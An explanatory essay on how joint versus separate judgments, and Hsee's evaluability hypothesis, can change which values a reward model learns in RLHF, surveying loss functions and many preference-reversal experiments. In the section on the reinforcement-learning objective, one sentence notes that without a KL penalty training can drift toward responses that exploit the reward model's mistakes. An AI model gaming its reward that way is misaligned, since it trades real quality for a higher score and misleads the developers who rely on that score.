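# Joint and separate judgments: which values a reward model learns when the two diverge

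## Reward models and the two ways of asking for a judgment

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer. Developers train it on judgments of such outputs by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to shape what the AI system produces. The judge usually either rates a single response or compares two and picks the better one. Psychologists have known since the early 1990s that people can prefer one of two options when they see them together and the other when they see each alone. So by choosing one form of question, a developer may unintentionally determine which values the reward model learns.

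In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors with 10 to 50 dollars to spend on a music dictionary in a used book store. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group read about both and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each read about and priced a single dictionary, which they were told was the only one in the store. According to Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, students who saw both offered an average of 19 dollars for A and 27 for B, while students who saw only one offered an average of 24 dollars for A and 20 for B.

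The 8-dollar gap among students who saw both books is far too large to be due to chance, but the 4-dollar gap in the other direction is borderline (p = 0.1). Hsee's data strongly support a shift of about 12 dollars between the two conditions (p < 0.001).

Suppose someone trains a model to predict these prices from the descriptions, then lets it choose stock for a shop. With only two dictionaries in the data, the model can learn only the combined value of 10,000 extra entries and a torn cover. That combination adds 8 dollars to the price in the side-by-side data and subtracts 4 dollars in the one-at-a-time data. A model trained on the side-by-side data would therefore stock B, and one trained on the one-at-a-time data would stock A. Given a wider range of dictionaries, the models could price the two attributes separately, and the first would presumably put more weight on entries and the second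 more on covers. Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary cannot tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

### What a reward model does

Reward models for chatbots are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. Next they collect judgments of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The second stage is needed because tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

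Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small component that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number, $r(x, y)$, which has to reflect everything the judges cared about.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n, in which the language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), a study of rating and comparison data, used $n = 64$. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, though developers can then train it on the selected responses, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

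The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model directly. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, typically the model after the imitation stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model has moved from it. The positive number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, training can drift towards responses that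 exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of being better.

### How developers collect the labels

Absolute ratings are the most familiar format. Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate each response with a whole number from 1 to 7, considering its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgment. A thumbs up or down is an absolute rating with only two possible answers, and it is simple enough to put under every message in a chat product.

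In a comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The interfaces vary a good deal, and Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows several of them. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint, so judges had to favor one response. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side during ordinary conversations.

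A language model can also be the judge. For their training data, Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, for 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. They asked for each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and recorded "equal" whenever the model's preference changed with the order.

Comparisons are the standard training data today. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition November 2026), most preference tuning uses models fitted to pairs. The lecture adds that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response and keeps ratings separately. Methods that learn from thumbs up and down are less common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a newer alternative, the rubric, in which an evaluator, often another language model, checks a response against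 explicit criteria, and a weighted sum of the results becomes the reward.

### The two loss functions

Developers fit a reward model by choosing a loss function, which measures how badly the model's scores match the labels, and adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small.

With ratings, the standard choice is squared error. Let $a$ be the rating that a judge gave to response $y$, and let $a'$ be the same rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, for example by $a' = (a-1)/6$ on a 1–7 scale. The loss is

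$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,a)}\Big[\big(\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)) - a'\big)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over all rated responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A rating of 4 becomes 0.5, and the model matches it exactly with a score of 0. A rating of 6 becomes about 0.83, which calls for a score of about 1.6. Each term involves a single response, and no other response to the prompt comes into it.

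Comparisons need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

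$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

with $y_w$ the response that the judge chose (the winner) and $y_l$ the one that lost. Take a pair that the model scores 2 and 1. It predicts that the first response wins 73% of the time. If the judge did choose the first, the loss on that pair is 0.31, and if the judge chose the second it is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the judge's order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same numbers, because only the difference enters the formula. Bansal and colleagues dropped every pair with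 the label "equal" before training, since this loss has no place for ties.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists have names for both situations. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) defines joint evaluation as judging several options presented together, so that people can compare them, and separate evaluation as judging each option in isolation. A joint–separate reversal occurs when people favour one option jointly and the other separately.

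Joint and separate evaluation are ends of a continuum. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a house hunter who views homes one at a time as they come on the market and inevitably compares each with those she has already seen. They count an evaluation as purely separate only when each person sees a single option. Few annotators see only one response. Someone who rates responses all afternoon will remember some of the earlier ones, particularly those that answered the same prompt, so a typical set of ratings lies some distance from the separate end.

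Evaluation mode (joint or separate) can also vary independently of evaluation scale, which is the kind of answer the judge has to give, such as a price, a number from 1 to 7, or a choice.

| | Judge sees one option | Judge sees both options |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is a number** | A 1–7 rating of one response; a price for one dictionary | A price for each of two dictionaries on the same page |
| **Answer is a verdict** | Thumbs up or down | Choosing the better of two responses |

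The dictionary experiment stays within the top row of the table because every student named a price. Only the mode changed, so the scale cannot explain the reversal. The study that first demonstrated such reversals, by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White in 1992, moved diagonally across the table, changing both the mode and the form of the answer. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour and considered two settlements. One paid them 600 dollars and the neighbour 800, and the other paid each side 500. When people saw both settlements and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the unequal one. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

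That matters because a change of scale can reverse preferences too. Read the Sequences also describes an experiment in which Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about a 29-in-36 chance of winning $2 and a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9. When asked for a price, people valued the long shot more, at an average of $2.11 against $1.25. When asked how attractive each gamble was, they rated the likelier win far higher, 13.2 against 7.5. The researchers' explanation was that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize, while a question about attractiveness draws attention to the odds.

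Ratings and comparisons of AI responses are in opposite corners of the table, like the two tasks in the neighbour study, because they differ both in whether annotators see the responses together and in whether they give a number or a choice. If annotators rate response A above response B but choose B when they see the pair, the cause may be the side-by-side view, the switch from a number to a choice, or just inconsistency from fatigue. An experiment to separate these explanations has to hold the scale fixed, for instance by asking for a 1–7 rating of each response while both are on the screen.

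### Judged in pairs, scored alone

A reward model fitted to comparisons normally scores one response to one prompt at a time. During training, the loss uses the difference between the scores of the two responses the judge compared, so both affect the model's parameters. Lambert describes the output as the relative likelihood that a piece of text is the chosen one, but the trained model computes it without an alternative as input.

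The reasons for working this way are mostly practical. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, points out that comparing every pair among $G$ candidate outputs takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgments. For 64 candidates, that is 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each candidate separately takes only 64 judgments. Comparing each candidate with only a few others takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but it makes a candidate's reward depend on which others it was compared with. A model that compares outputs directly may also change its judgment when their order changes, which would produce contradictory training signals about the same pair. The paper therefore uses pairwise preferences to train its reward model and single scores to train the image generator.

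A reward model normally scores one response at a time, and a chatbot user normally sees only one. Apart from the occasional side-by-side test, the user never sees the other 63 answers that best-of-n discarded. The usual pipeline therefore uses judgments from people who could see an alternative to choose responses for people who cannot. This could help or hurt the user. A student who buys a torn dictionary with 20,000 entries because it was next to one with half as many will have nothing at home to make that number look impressive, but she will be able to look up twice as many words.

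## Why some qualities are hard to judge in isolation

Hsee explained the dictionary prices with the evaluability hypothesis. Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell, without a comparison, whether a known value of some attribute is good or bad. According to the hypothesis, when one option is better on a hard-to-evaluate attribute and the other is better on an easy-to-evaluate one, the hard attribute has less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and the easy attribute has more.

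A value can be clear and still be hard to evaluate. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs 50 dollars a night. The traveller knows what a dollar is worth but cannot tell whether the room is a bargain without some idea of local prices.

### How information shapes an evaluation

In the simplest case, the options differ in a single attribute. Suppose two business school applicants differ only in their scores on the GMAT, an entrance exam, with one scoring 610 and the other 590. The admissions officers care about the score and know that higher is better, so an officer who sees both applicants will prefer the one with 610. If two officers see one applicant each, how their evaluations compare depends on what they know about GMAT scores. Hsee and colleagues represent this with an evaluation function, a curve that gives the judge's evaluation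 of each possible value, and they work through three states of knowledge.

An officer who knows only that higher is better can't tell whether 610 or 590 is a good score. Some officers will guess that the score is good and others that it is bad, so the average evaluation is neutral for both applicants and the function is a flat line. Total ignorance is rare, though. Most people would assume from other tests that a score of 0 is terrible, which gives the line a little slope.

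Now suppose the officers know the average score. They can sort applicants into good and bad but can't distinguish much within each group, so the function looks like a step. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and get about the same mark. If it is 600, one looks good and the other bad. With real judges, the function would be an S-shaped curve instead, because they can guess that 601 is barely better than average and that 700 is a lot better.

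Officers who know the best and worst possible scores can place any score between them, which turns the function into a slope. A narrower range makes the slope steeper. A 20-point gap covers a fifth of a range from 550 to 650, but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by Beattie and Baron that changing the range affected people's evaluations only of unfamiliar things. People who know an attribute well presumably have its range in mind already.

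Yes-or-no attributes are often easy to evaluate for the same reason. A vase at a flea market is either broken or whole, so a buyer who sees only one vase knows whether it is in the better condition. The dictionary's torn cover was easy to judge in the same way.

### The score study

Hsee and colleagues tested this account by asking 294 college students to rate the potential of Jane, a fictional foreign applicant to a university, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). All the students read that Jane had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country, that the exam was a good measure of a person's potential to succeed in college, and that higher scores were better. Each student saw only one of four scores, so every evaluation was separate. Students also got one of three amounts of background: nothing about the distribution of scores, the average (1,250), or the worst and best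 scores (1,100 and 1,400). That made 12 groups of about 25 people. The average ratings were as follows.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no background rated Jane only 0.7 higher when her exam score was 300 points higher, and no two of their ratings differ significantly. Students who knew the average rated her 2.3 higher for the same 300 points, and most of the rise came between 1,200 and 1,300, which lie on either side of the average. Students who knew the range rated her 5.3 higher at the top score than at the bottom one, and all four of their ratings differ significantly from one another.

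The first row does rise a little at every step. The study could easily have missed a real but gentle slope with groups this small. Hsee and colleagues suspect that the students drew on what they knew of other tests. The last row is steepest in the middle, probably because students treated the midpoint of the range as an average.

The exam had about seven times as much influence in the last row as in the first, though its importance had not changed. A model fitted to the first row would put almost no weight on the exam, even though every student had read that it was a good measure of what they were rating.

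Hsee and colleagues describe a similar effect in a question about public spending. A 1992 survey by Desvousges and others asked separate groups of people what they would pay each year to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars. The answers barely changed with the number of birds because few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of bird deaths, so the result doesn't show that people don't care how many die. Frederick and Fischhoff found that people were much more sensitive to quantity when the same people evaluated several amounts. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014) uses "evaluability bias" for the general tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, when on reflection people would think other criteria more relevant.

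### How two attributes produce a reversal

When options differ on only one attribute, evaluating them separately can blur a preference but should not reverse it. A reversal needs a second attribute that favours the other option. Suppose option J is better on an attribute that is hard to judge in isolation, and option S is better on one that is easy to judge. People who see both options can compare them on each attribute and notice both advantages, while people who see only one will mostly miss J's advantage but still notice S's.

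Hsee and colleagues make this argument in words, and a little algebra shows how much it requires. Let $D_h$ be the value that people place on J's advantage on the hard attribute when they see both options, and $D_e$ the value they place on S's advantage on the easy one. In separate evaluation, only a share $s_h$ of the first advantage and a share $s_e$ of the second still affects the judgments. People then prefer J jointly if $D_h > D_e$, and S separately if $s_h D_h < s_e D_e$. Both hold at once when

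$$1 < \frac{D_h}{D_e} < \frac{s_e}{s_h}.$$

Suppose that separate evaluation preserves 90% of the easy advantage and 30% of the hard one. A reversal then requires J's advantage to be worth more than S's, but less than three times as much. If people care too little about the hard attribute, or the options differ too little on it, S wins in both modes. If J's advantage is large enough, the remaining 30% still lets J win in both. If the two attributes are equally hard to judge, the right-hand side equals 1 and no reversal is possible.

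### Switching a reversal off and on

We can test the hypothesis using that last condition, by keeping the options the same and changing only how easy they are to evaluate. Hsee did this with 202 students and two imaginary CD changers, machines that hold several discs at once. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that distortion was a measure of sound quality and that lower was better. Some also learned that most CD changers on the market fell between 0.002% (best) and 0.012% (worst). Hsee and colleagues give the average prices, in dollars, that students were willing to pay.

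| Information and mode | 5 discs, low distortion | 20 discs, high distortion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range, joint | 228 | 204 | +24 |
| No range, separate | 212 | 256 | −44 |
| Range given, joint | 222 | 186 | +36 |
| Range given, separate | 222 | 177 | +45 |

Students who weren't told the range offered more for the better-sounding machine when they saw both, and more for the bigger machine when they saw only one. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that capacity had its full influence in separate evaluation and distortion had none, the first two rows imply that the 15 extra discs were worth 44 dollars and the lower distortion 68. One sentence about the range removed the reversal, and students who read it offered more for the better-sounding machine in both modes, by similar amounts.

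Hsee also checked whether the sentence giving the range had made distortion easier to judge. Students who had priced a single machine rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much of an idea they had of how good its distortion figure was. The average was 1.98 without the range and 2.53 with it, while the average for capacity stayed at about 3.2. Students still found distortion harder to judge than capacity, but the modest improvement was enough to change their prices.

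Most of the change came from the 20-disc machine, whose separate price fell by 79 dollars when students learned the range. The separate price of the 5-disc machine rose by only 10 dollars. Students without the range seem to have assumed that 0.01% was fine, perhaps because it sounds like very little distortion. If so, people who cannot evaluate an attribute do not always treat it as neutral. Here they would have assumed that both machines had low distortion, which mainly raised the price of the one with more.

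In another experiment, Hsee produced a preference reversal by explaining what one score meant. He asked 98 students to price imaginary televisions, each labeled with two scores. One television scored 90 for "Clarity" and 9 for "Warranty", and the other scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher scores were better, so both attributes were hard to evaluate. The clearer television got higher offers whether students saw both televisions or only one, although the difference was not significant when they saw only one. Then Hsee told them that the warranty score was a number of months. Students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer one, but students who saw only one now offered more for the one with the longer warranty.

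This experiment is the weaker of the two because every student answered the uninformed version first and the separate preference for the longer warranty could be chance (p = 0.12). The overall shift between modes is still significant (p < 0.01). The CD changer study used different students for each condition, and its separate preference for the bigger machine was clear (p < 0.01). Both studies relied on students and imaginary purchases, but together they are strong evidence that unequal evaluability can cause a reversal. Rival explanations based only on the attributes' importance do not easily explain the CD changer result, since learning the range of distortion should not change how much anyone cares about sound.

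### A model of the uncertain judge

Hsee and colleagues describe the flat line, the step and the slope without deriving them from anything deeper. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, obtain similar shapes by assuming that people are unsure how much an option is worth to them. The judge in their model starts with an expectation $m$ of the option's value. Thinking about the option then yields a noisy estimate of its true value $u$. A judge who combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, will on average arrive at

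$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)\,m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_p$ measures how widely the judge thinks such options vary in value, and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ measures the noise in the estimate. The fraction $\lambda$ is the slope of the evaluation function. A judge with a very noisy estimate has a $\lambda$ near 0 and gives every option about the same value, $m$. That would fit the odd prices for the CD changers, because $m$ depends on the judge's expectations, and students may have expected a new machine to sound good. As the noise shrinks, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the judge's evaluations follow the true values.

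The step comes from a reference point. A judge who cannot say how good an option is can often tell whether it is better than something familiar, and learning that it is better rules out all lower values. Suppose the judge knows the familiar thing's value exactly and always compares the two correctly. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the judge's uncertainty about the option's value before the comparison. If the judge's estimate equaled the reference point, learning "better" raises it by about $0.8\sigma$ and learning "worse" lowers it by the same amount. If the estimate was already $2\sigma$ above the reference point, "better" adds only about $0.06\sigma$. Evaluations therefore jump at the reference point and change more slowly further away.

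The jump shrinks as $\sigma$ falls, and a judge with no uncertainty shows no jump. Comparisons should therefore have the largest effect on the judges who know least, as the evaluability hypothesis also implies. Dean and colleagues say their model explains differences between joint and separate evaluation, among other patterns. They also cite experiments in which Graeber and Enke reduced people's uncertainty and found that comparison points had less influence.

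### General Evaluability Theory

Hsee and Zhang's *General Evaluability Theory* (2010) extends the idea beyond preference reversals to value sensitivity, meaning how much people's reactions vary with the value of something they care about, such as income, petrol prices or the temperature outside. In the terms used above, this is the steepness of the evaluation function. According to the theory, value sensitivity depends on the evaluation mode, the judge's knowledge of the attribute, and whether sensitivity to the attribute is innate or learned.

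The dictionary and CD changer examples show the roles of evaluation mode and knowledge. Interviews described in Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* illustrate the contrast between innate and learned sensitivity. Hsee and other researchers asked residents of 31 Chinese cities how happy they were with the winter temperature of their homes and with their jewellery. People in warmer homes were happier with the temperature, both within a city and between cities. Homes averaged 18.6°C in Beijing and 15°C in Nanjing, and residents' average happiness ratings were 5.18 and 4.6 respectively.

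Jewellery followed a different pattern. Within a city, people with more valuable jewellery tended to be happier with it. But happiness ratings were almost the same in Shanghai (4.74) and Wuhan (4.65), even though the average value was 9,700 yuan in Shanghai and 4,300 in Wuhan. People see their neighbours' jewellery but not that of strangers in another city, so comparisons within a city are closer to joint evaluation and comparisons between cities are closer to separate evaluation. People can tell that they are cold without comparing themselves with anyone else. The interviews were not an experiment, and cities differ in more than their heating, but social comparison alone would not explain why residents of warmer cities were happier with their homes.

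It is hard to guess which attributes have an innate scale. *On the Evaluability of Effort* applied the theory to mental and physical effort, which people might be expected to judge by feel. Participants judged the effort of memory, movement and perception tasks separately and jointly. Their judgments of memory and movement effort stayed much the same either way, but their judgments of perceptual effort changed.

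One factor can make up for the lack of another. Knowing the range helped people judge the CD changers almost as much as seeing them side by side could have, and people seem to react to a cold room without either knowledge or comparison. Evaluation mode should therefore matter most for attributes that people have no innate sense of and know little about. The judge's approach also matters, since people who go by feeling are less sensitive to quantities than people who calculate, according to *When Is More Better?* (2005).

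### Experts and novices

How easy an attribute is to judge depends partly on what the judge knows, so there is no fixed list of easy and hard attributes. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, give the example of 4K televisions, which are all so large that most shoppers cannot judge a screen's size by itself, though electronics shop staff probably can. Similarly, Hsee and colleagues say that someone who knows the usual cholesterol readings may find a cholesterol figure easier to evaluate than health itself, while the figure means little to anyone else. Knowledge also comes in degrees. Business students have a fair idea of what graduates earn, but Hsee and colleagues suggest that even they find a salary easier to evaluate when they can compare it with another.

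*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) observes that, in published experiments, the attribute people can easily judge alone is often qualitative, and the one they need a comparison for is almost always a quantity. But students in the 1990s had no trouble judging the capacity of a CD changer, also a quantity, on its own, because they knew roughly how many discs such a machine could hold.

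The surest way to find out whether a quality is hard to judge in isolation is to ask the judges. In an experiment about hiring a programmer, Hsee asked students to rate how clear an idea they had of what each qualification was worth, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.7 for a grade average from their own university and 2.1 for the number of programs the candidate had written in an unfamiliar language. An employer who used that language every day might well have had a clearer idea of what the programs were worth than the grades. Annotators of AI responses can differ in the same way, so an expert and a novice who want the same things from an answer may still rate it differently when they see it alone.

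## Documented reversals between joint and separate judgments

Researchers have found joint–separate reversals in hiring, shopping, voting, charitable giving and settling disputes. In most of them, people give more weight to an amount, such as money, ice cream or lives saved, when they see both options, and more weight to something that looks good or bad by itself, such as a flaw, an unfair split or a share of a total, when they see only one. Some of these reversals rest on a single old questionnaire, and recent attempts to repeat two of the best-known studies only partly succeeded.

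### A larger amount against a visible flaw

Hsee asked 112 students in Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Both candidates were new graduates. One had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's 5-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had a 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the more experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades.

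The $2,000 gap in joint evaluation could be chance (p = 0.1), but the separate gap and the overall shift are very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). In the dictionary experiment, the separate gap was the one that could be chance. Both experiments show clearly that the evaluation mode changed how much each attribute counted, but they leave some doubt about whether the preference reversed.

Reasonable employers could hire either programmer, but in the pairs Hsee (1998) used in *Less Is Better*, one option was simply better. He told 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Another 98 students saw life-size drawings with no measurements, in which the larger serving exactly filled its cup.

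A further 104 students said how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The small set had 24 pieces, all intact. The large set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces than the small set.

| Options and mode | Larger amount | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with measurements, separate | $1.66 | $2.26 |
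| Ice cream with measurements, joint | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings, separate | $1.80 | $2.23 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings, joint | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, separate | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinnerware, joint | $32.03 | $29.70 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Hsee points out that nobody knowingly chose the worse option, because the students who preferred it had never seen the better one. But a model fitted to the separate prices would learn that adding seven good pieces and nine broken ones to a set lowers its value by about $9.

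Hsee's explanation is that most people cannot tell whether 7 ounces is a generous serving, so they judge it against the size of the cup. He expected the cup to influence people in the ice cream business less, because they know what 7 ounces is worth. He did not test this, but the economist John List later compared experts and amateurs in another trade, using real money.

Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, describe that experiment, which List first published as *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002). Visitors to a sports card market bid their own money in an auction whose rules gave them no reason to bid anything but what the cards were worth to them. One bundle held ten baseball cards with a book value of about $15. The other held the same ten and three more in poor condition, for a book value of about $18. Here too,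 bidders offered more for the smaller bundle in separate evaluation and more for the larger one in joint evaluation. The reversal was weaker among professional dealers, as one would expect if they already knew what the cards were worth.

The card market also suggests that suspicion about quality doesn't fully explain the reversals. A shopper who sees broken saucers might reasonably suspect that the intact plates are shoddy too, but an independent company had graded List's cards, so bidders had the same information about quality in both modes. Even so, the 13-card bundle fetched more when the ten-card bundle was next to it.

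Voters may react to candidates in a similar way. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1993 working paper by Lowenthal about two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a misdemeanour, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first when choosing between the two, but rated the second more favourably when they evaluated the candidates separately.

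They also quote a 1984 suggestion by Marsh about teaching. In the Dr. Fox studies, students rated slick lecturers who said little of substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh argued that students can judge a speaker's expressiveness in isolation but have no clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students would give content more weight if they compared lectures with more and less of it. This was only a prediction, but the situation he described is similar to rating a fluent answer from a chatbot.

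### One's own payoff against fairness

In the 1992 neighbour study, most people picked the unequal settlement (600 dollars for themselves, 800 for the neighbour) over 500 each when they saw both, but rated the equal one higher when they saw one at a time. Hsee and colleagues argue that a person who sees only the unequal settlement cannot tell whether 600 dollars is a good result, but can easily see that the neighbour is getting more. Seeing both settlements makes it obvious that equality would cost them 100 dollars.

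Bazerman and other colleagues found the same pattern in 1994 when they asked business students about imaginary job offers. Some offers had a higher salary, but the company would pay people with similar backgrounds even more. Others had a lower salary, but the company would pay people with similar backgrounds the same. Students found the higher salary more acceptable in joint evaluation and the equal pay more acceptable in separate evaluation. A similar reversal occurred when the lower-paying offer instead came with fair procedures for handling grievances.

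Preferences between salaries can reverse even when the options involve no comparison with colleagues. In an unpublished 1993 study, Hsee compared two four-year salary plans, one with falling pay but a larger total and one with rising pay but a smaller total. People slightly preferred the plan with the larger total when they saw both, but favored the plan with rising pay when they saw only one.

When a reversal involves fairness, it is much less obvious that the separate judgment is the mistaken one than when it involves an overfilled ice cream cup. Overfilling gives the buyer no useful information except how much ice cream there is. But a new employee who is paid less than her peers may also have lower status and an awkward relationship with them, so Hsee regards fairness as a legitimate reason to turn a job down.

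### Importance across categories and within one

Other experiments compared options that have almost nothing in common. In 1994 Kahneman and Ritov showed people headlines about public problems and asked how much they would contribute to solving them. One headline described skin cancer from sun exposure among farm workers, and another described Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out. People who saw both headlines offered more to help the farm workers, but among people who saw only one, those who read about the mammals offered more.

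Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade later found a similar reversal between multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing on Asian coral reefs. People considered the cancer more important in joint evaluation but the fishing more important in separate evaluation. Their predictions of how satisfying it would be to contribute reversed in the same way.

Hsee and colleagues explain these results with norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. When people evaluate something in isolation, they tend to think of typical members of its category and judge it against those. Myeloma among the elderly may seem minor compared with other human health problems, while cyanide fishing stands out among ecological ones. Only someone who sees both problems has reason to ask whether human health matters more than reefs.

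Hsee's study of gifts shows how strongly a gift's category can affect how people judge it. He asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them a goodbye present. Half read about a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. The others read about a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50. Students rated the giver of the scarf as more generous, at 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 5.00 for the giver of the coat (p < 0.01). The study had no joint condition, so it can't show whether the ratings would reverse if students judged both gifts together.

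Information about the range removed a reversal in the CD changer study, but in the gift study it made the cheaper gift look more generous. The two CD changers shared one range, so knowing it put judges' ratings in the right order, while the coat and the scarf each had their own. A frame of reference therefore helps judges compare options only if it fits all of them.

Irwin and colleagues (1993) compared better air quality in Denver with a video recorder for one's own television. Most people picked the cleaner air when they had to choose, but most offered more money for the video recorder when they valued each one separately. This may be because the two goods belong to different categories, but embarrassment may also explain it. Hsee and colleagues suggest that someone choosing directly between the two could feel selfish for putting a small personal benefit above a whole city's air.

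Joint evaluation shifted people from equality towards their own interest in the neighbour study, but from their own interest towards the public good in the Denver study. A developer who wants a reward model to learn less selfish values therefore can't rely on either joint or separate evaluation.

### How many lives, and what share of them

In the bird survey, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds barely changed the answers. This is a standard example of scope insensitivity, in which the size of a problem has too little influence on how much people value solving it. Each group of respondents saw only one number, so the survey could not produce a reversal. A reversal requires a second feature that is easier to judge than the number and favors the other option.

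Proportions can sway separate judgments. Hsee and colleagues describe one programme that would save 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that would save 80% of 5,000. The first would save 10,000 birds and the second only 4,000, but 80% sounds much better than 20%, so they expect people to favour the second when each programme is judged separately. The example is a variant of a 1997 finding by Fetherstonhaugh and others that participants gave more support to saving a fixed number of lives when fewer lives were at risk. In the same year, Baron showed that this focus on proportions was strongest when different people judged each case, and weaker when the same people compared them.

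Kogut and Ritov (2005) compared appeals for one particular person in need with appeals for several people. Donors who saw only one appeal gave more when it was for the single person, but the preferences of donors who saw both shifted towards the group.

*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports four experiments on whether donors overlook the number of lives a charity saves per dollar. In the first, 94 Americans read about one or both of two charities. For every $1,000 donated, charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 if it was A and $254 if it was B. People who saw both said they would give an average of $310 to A and $102 to B.

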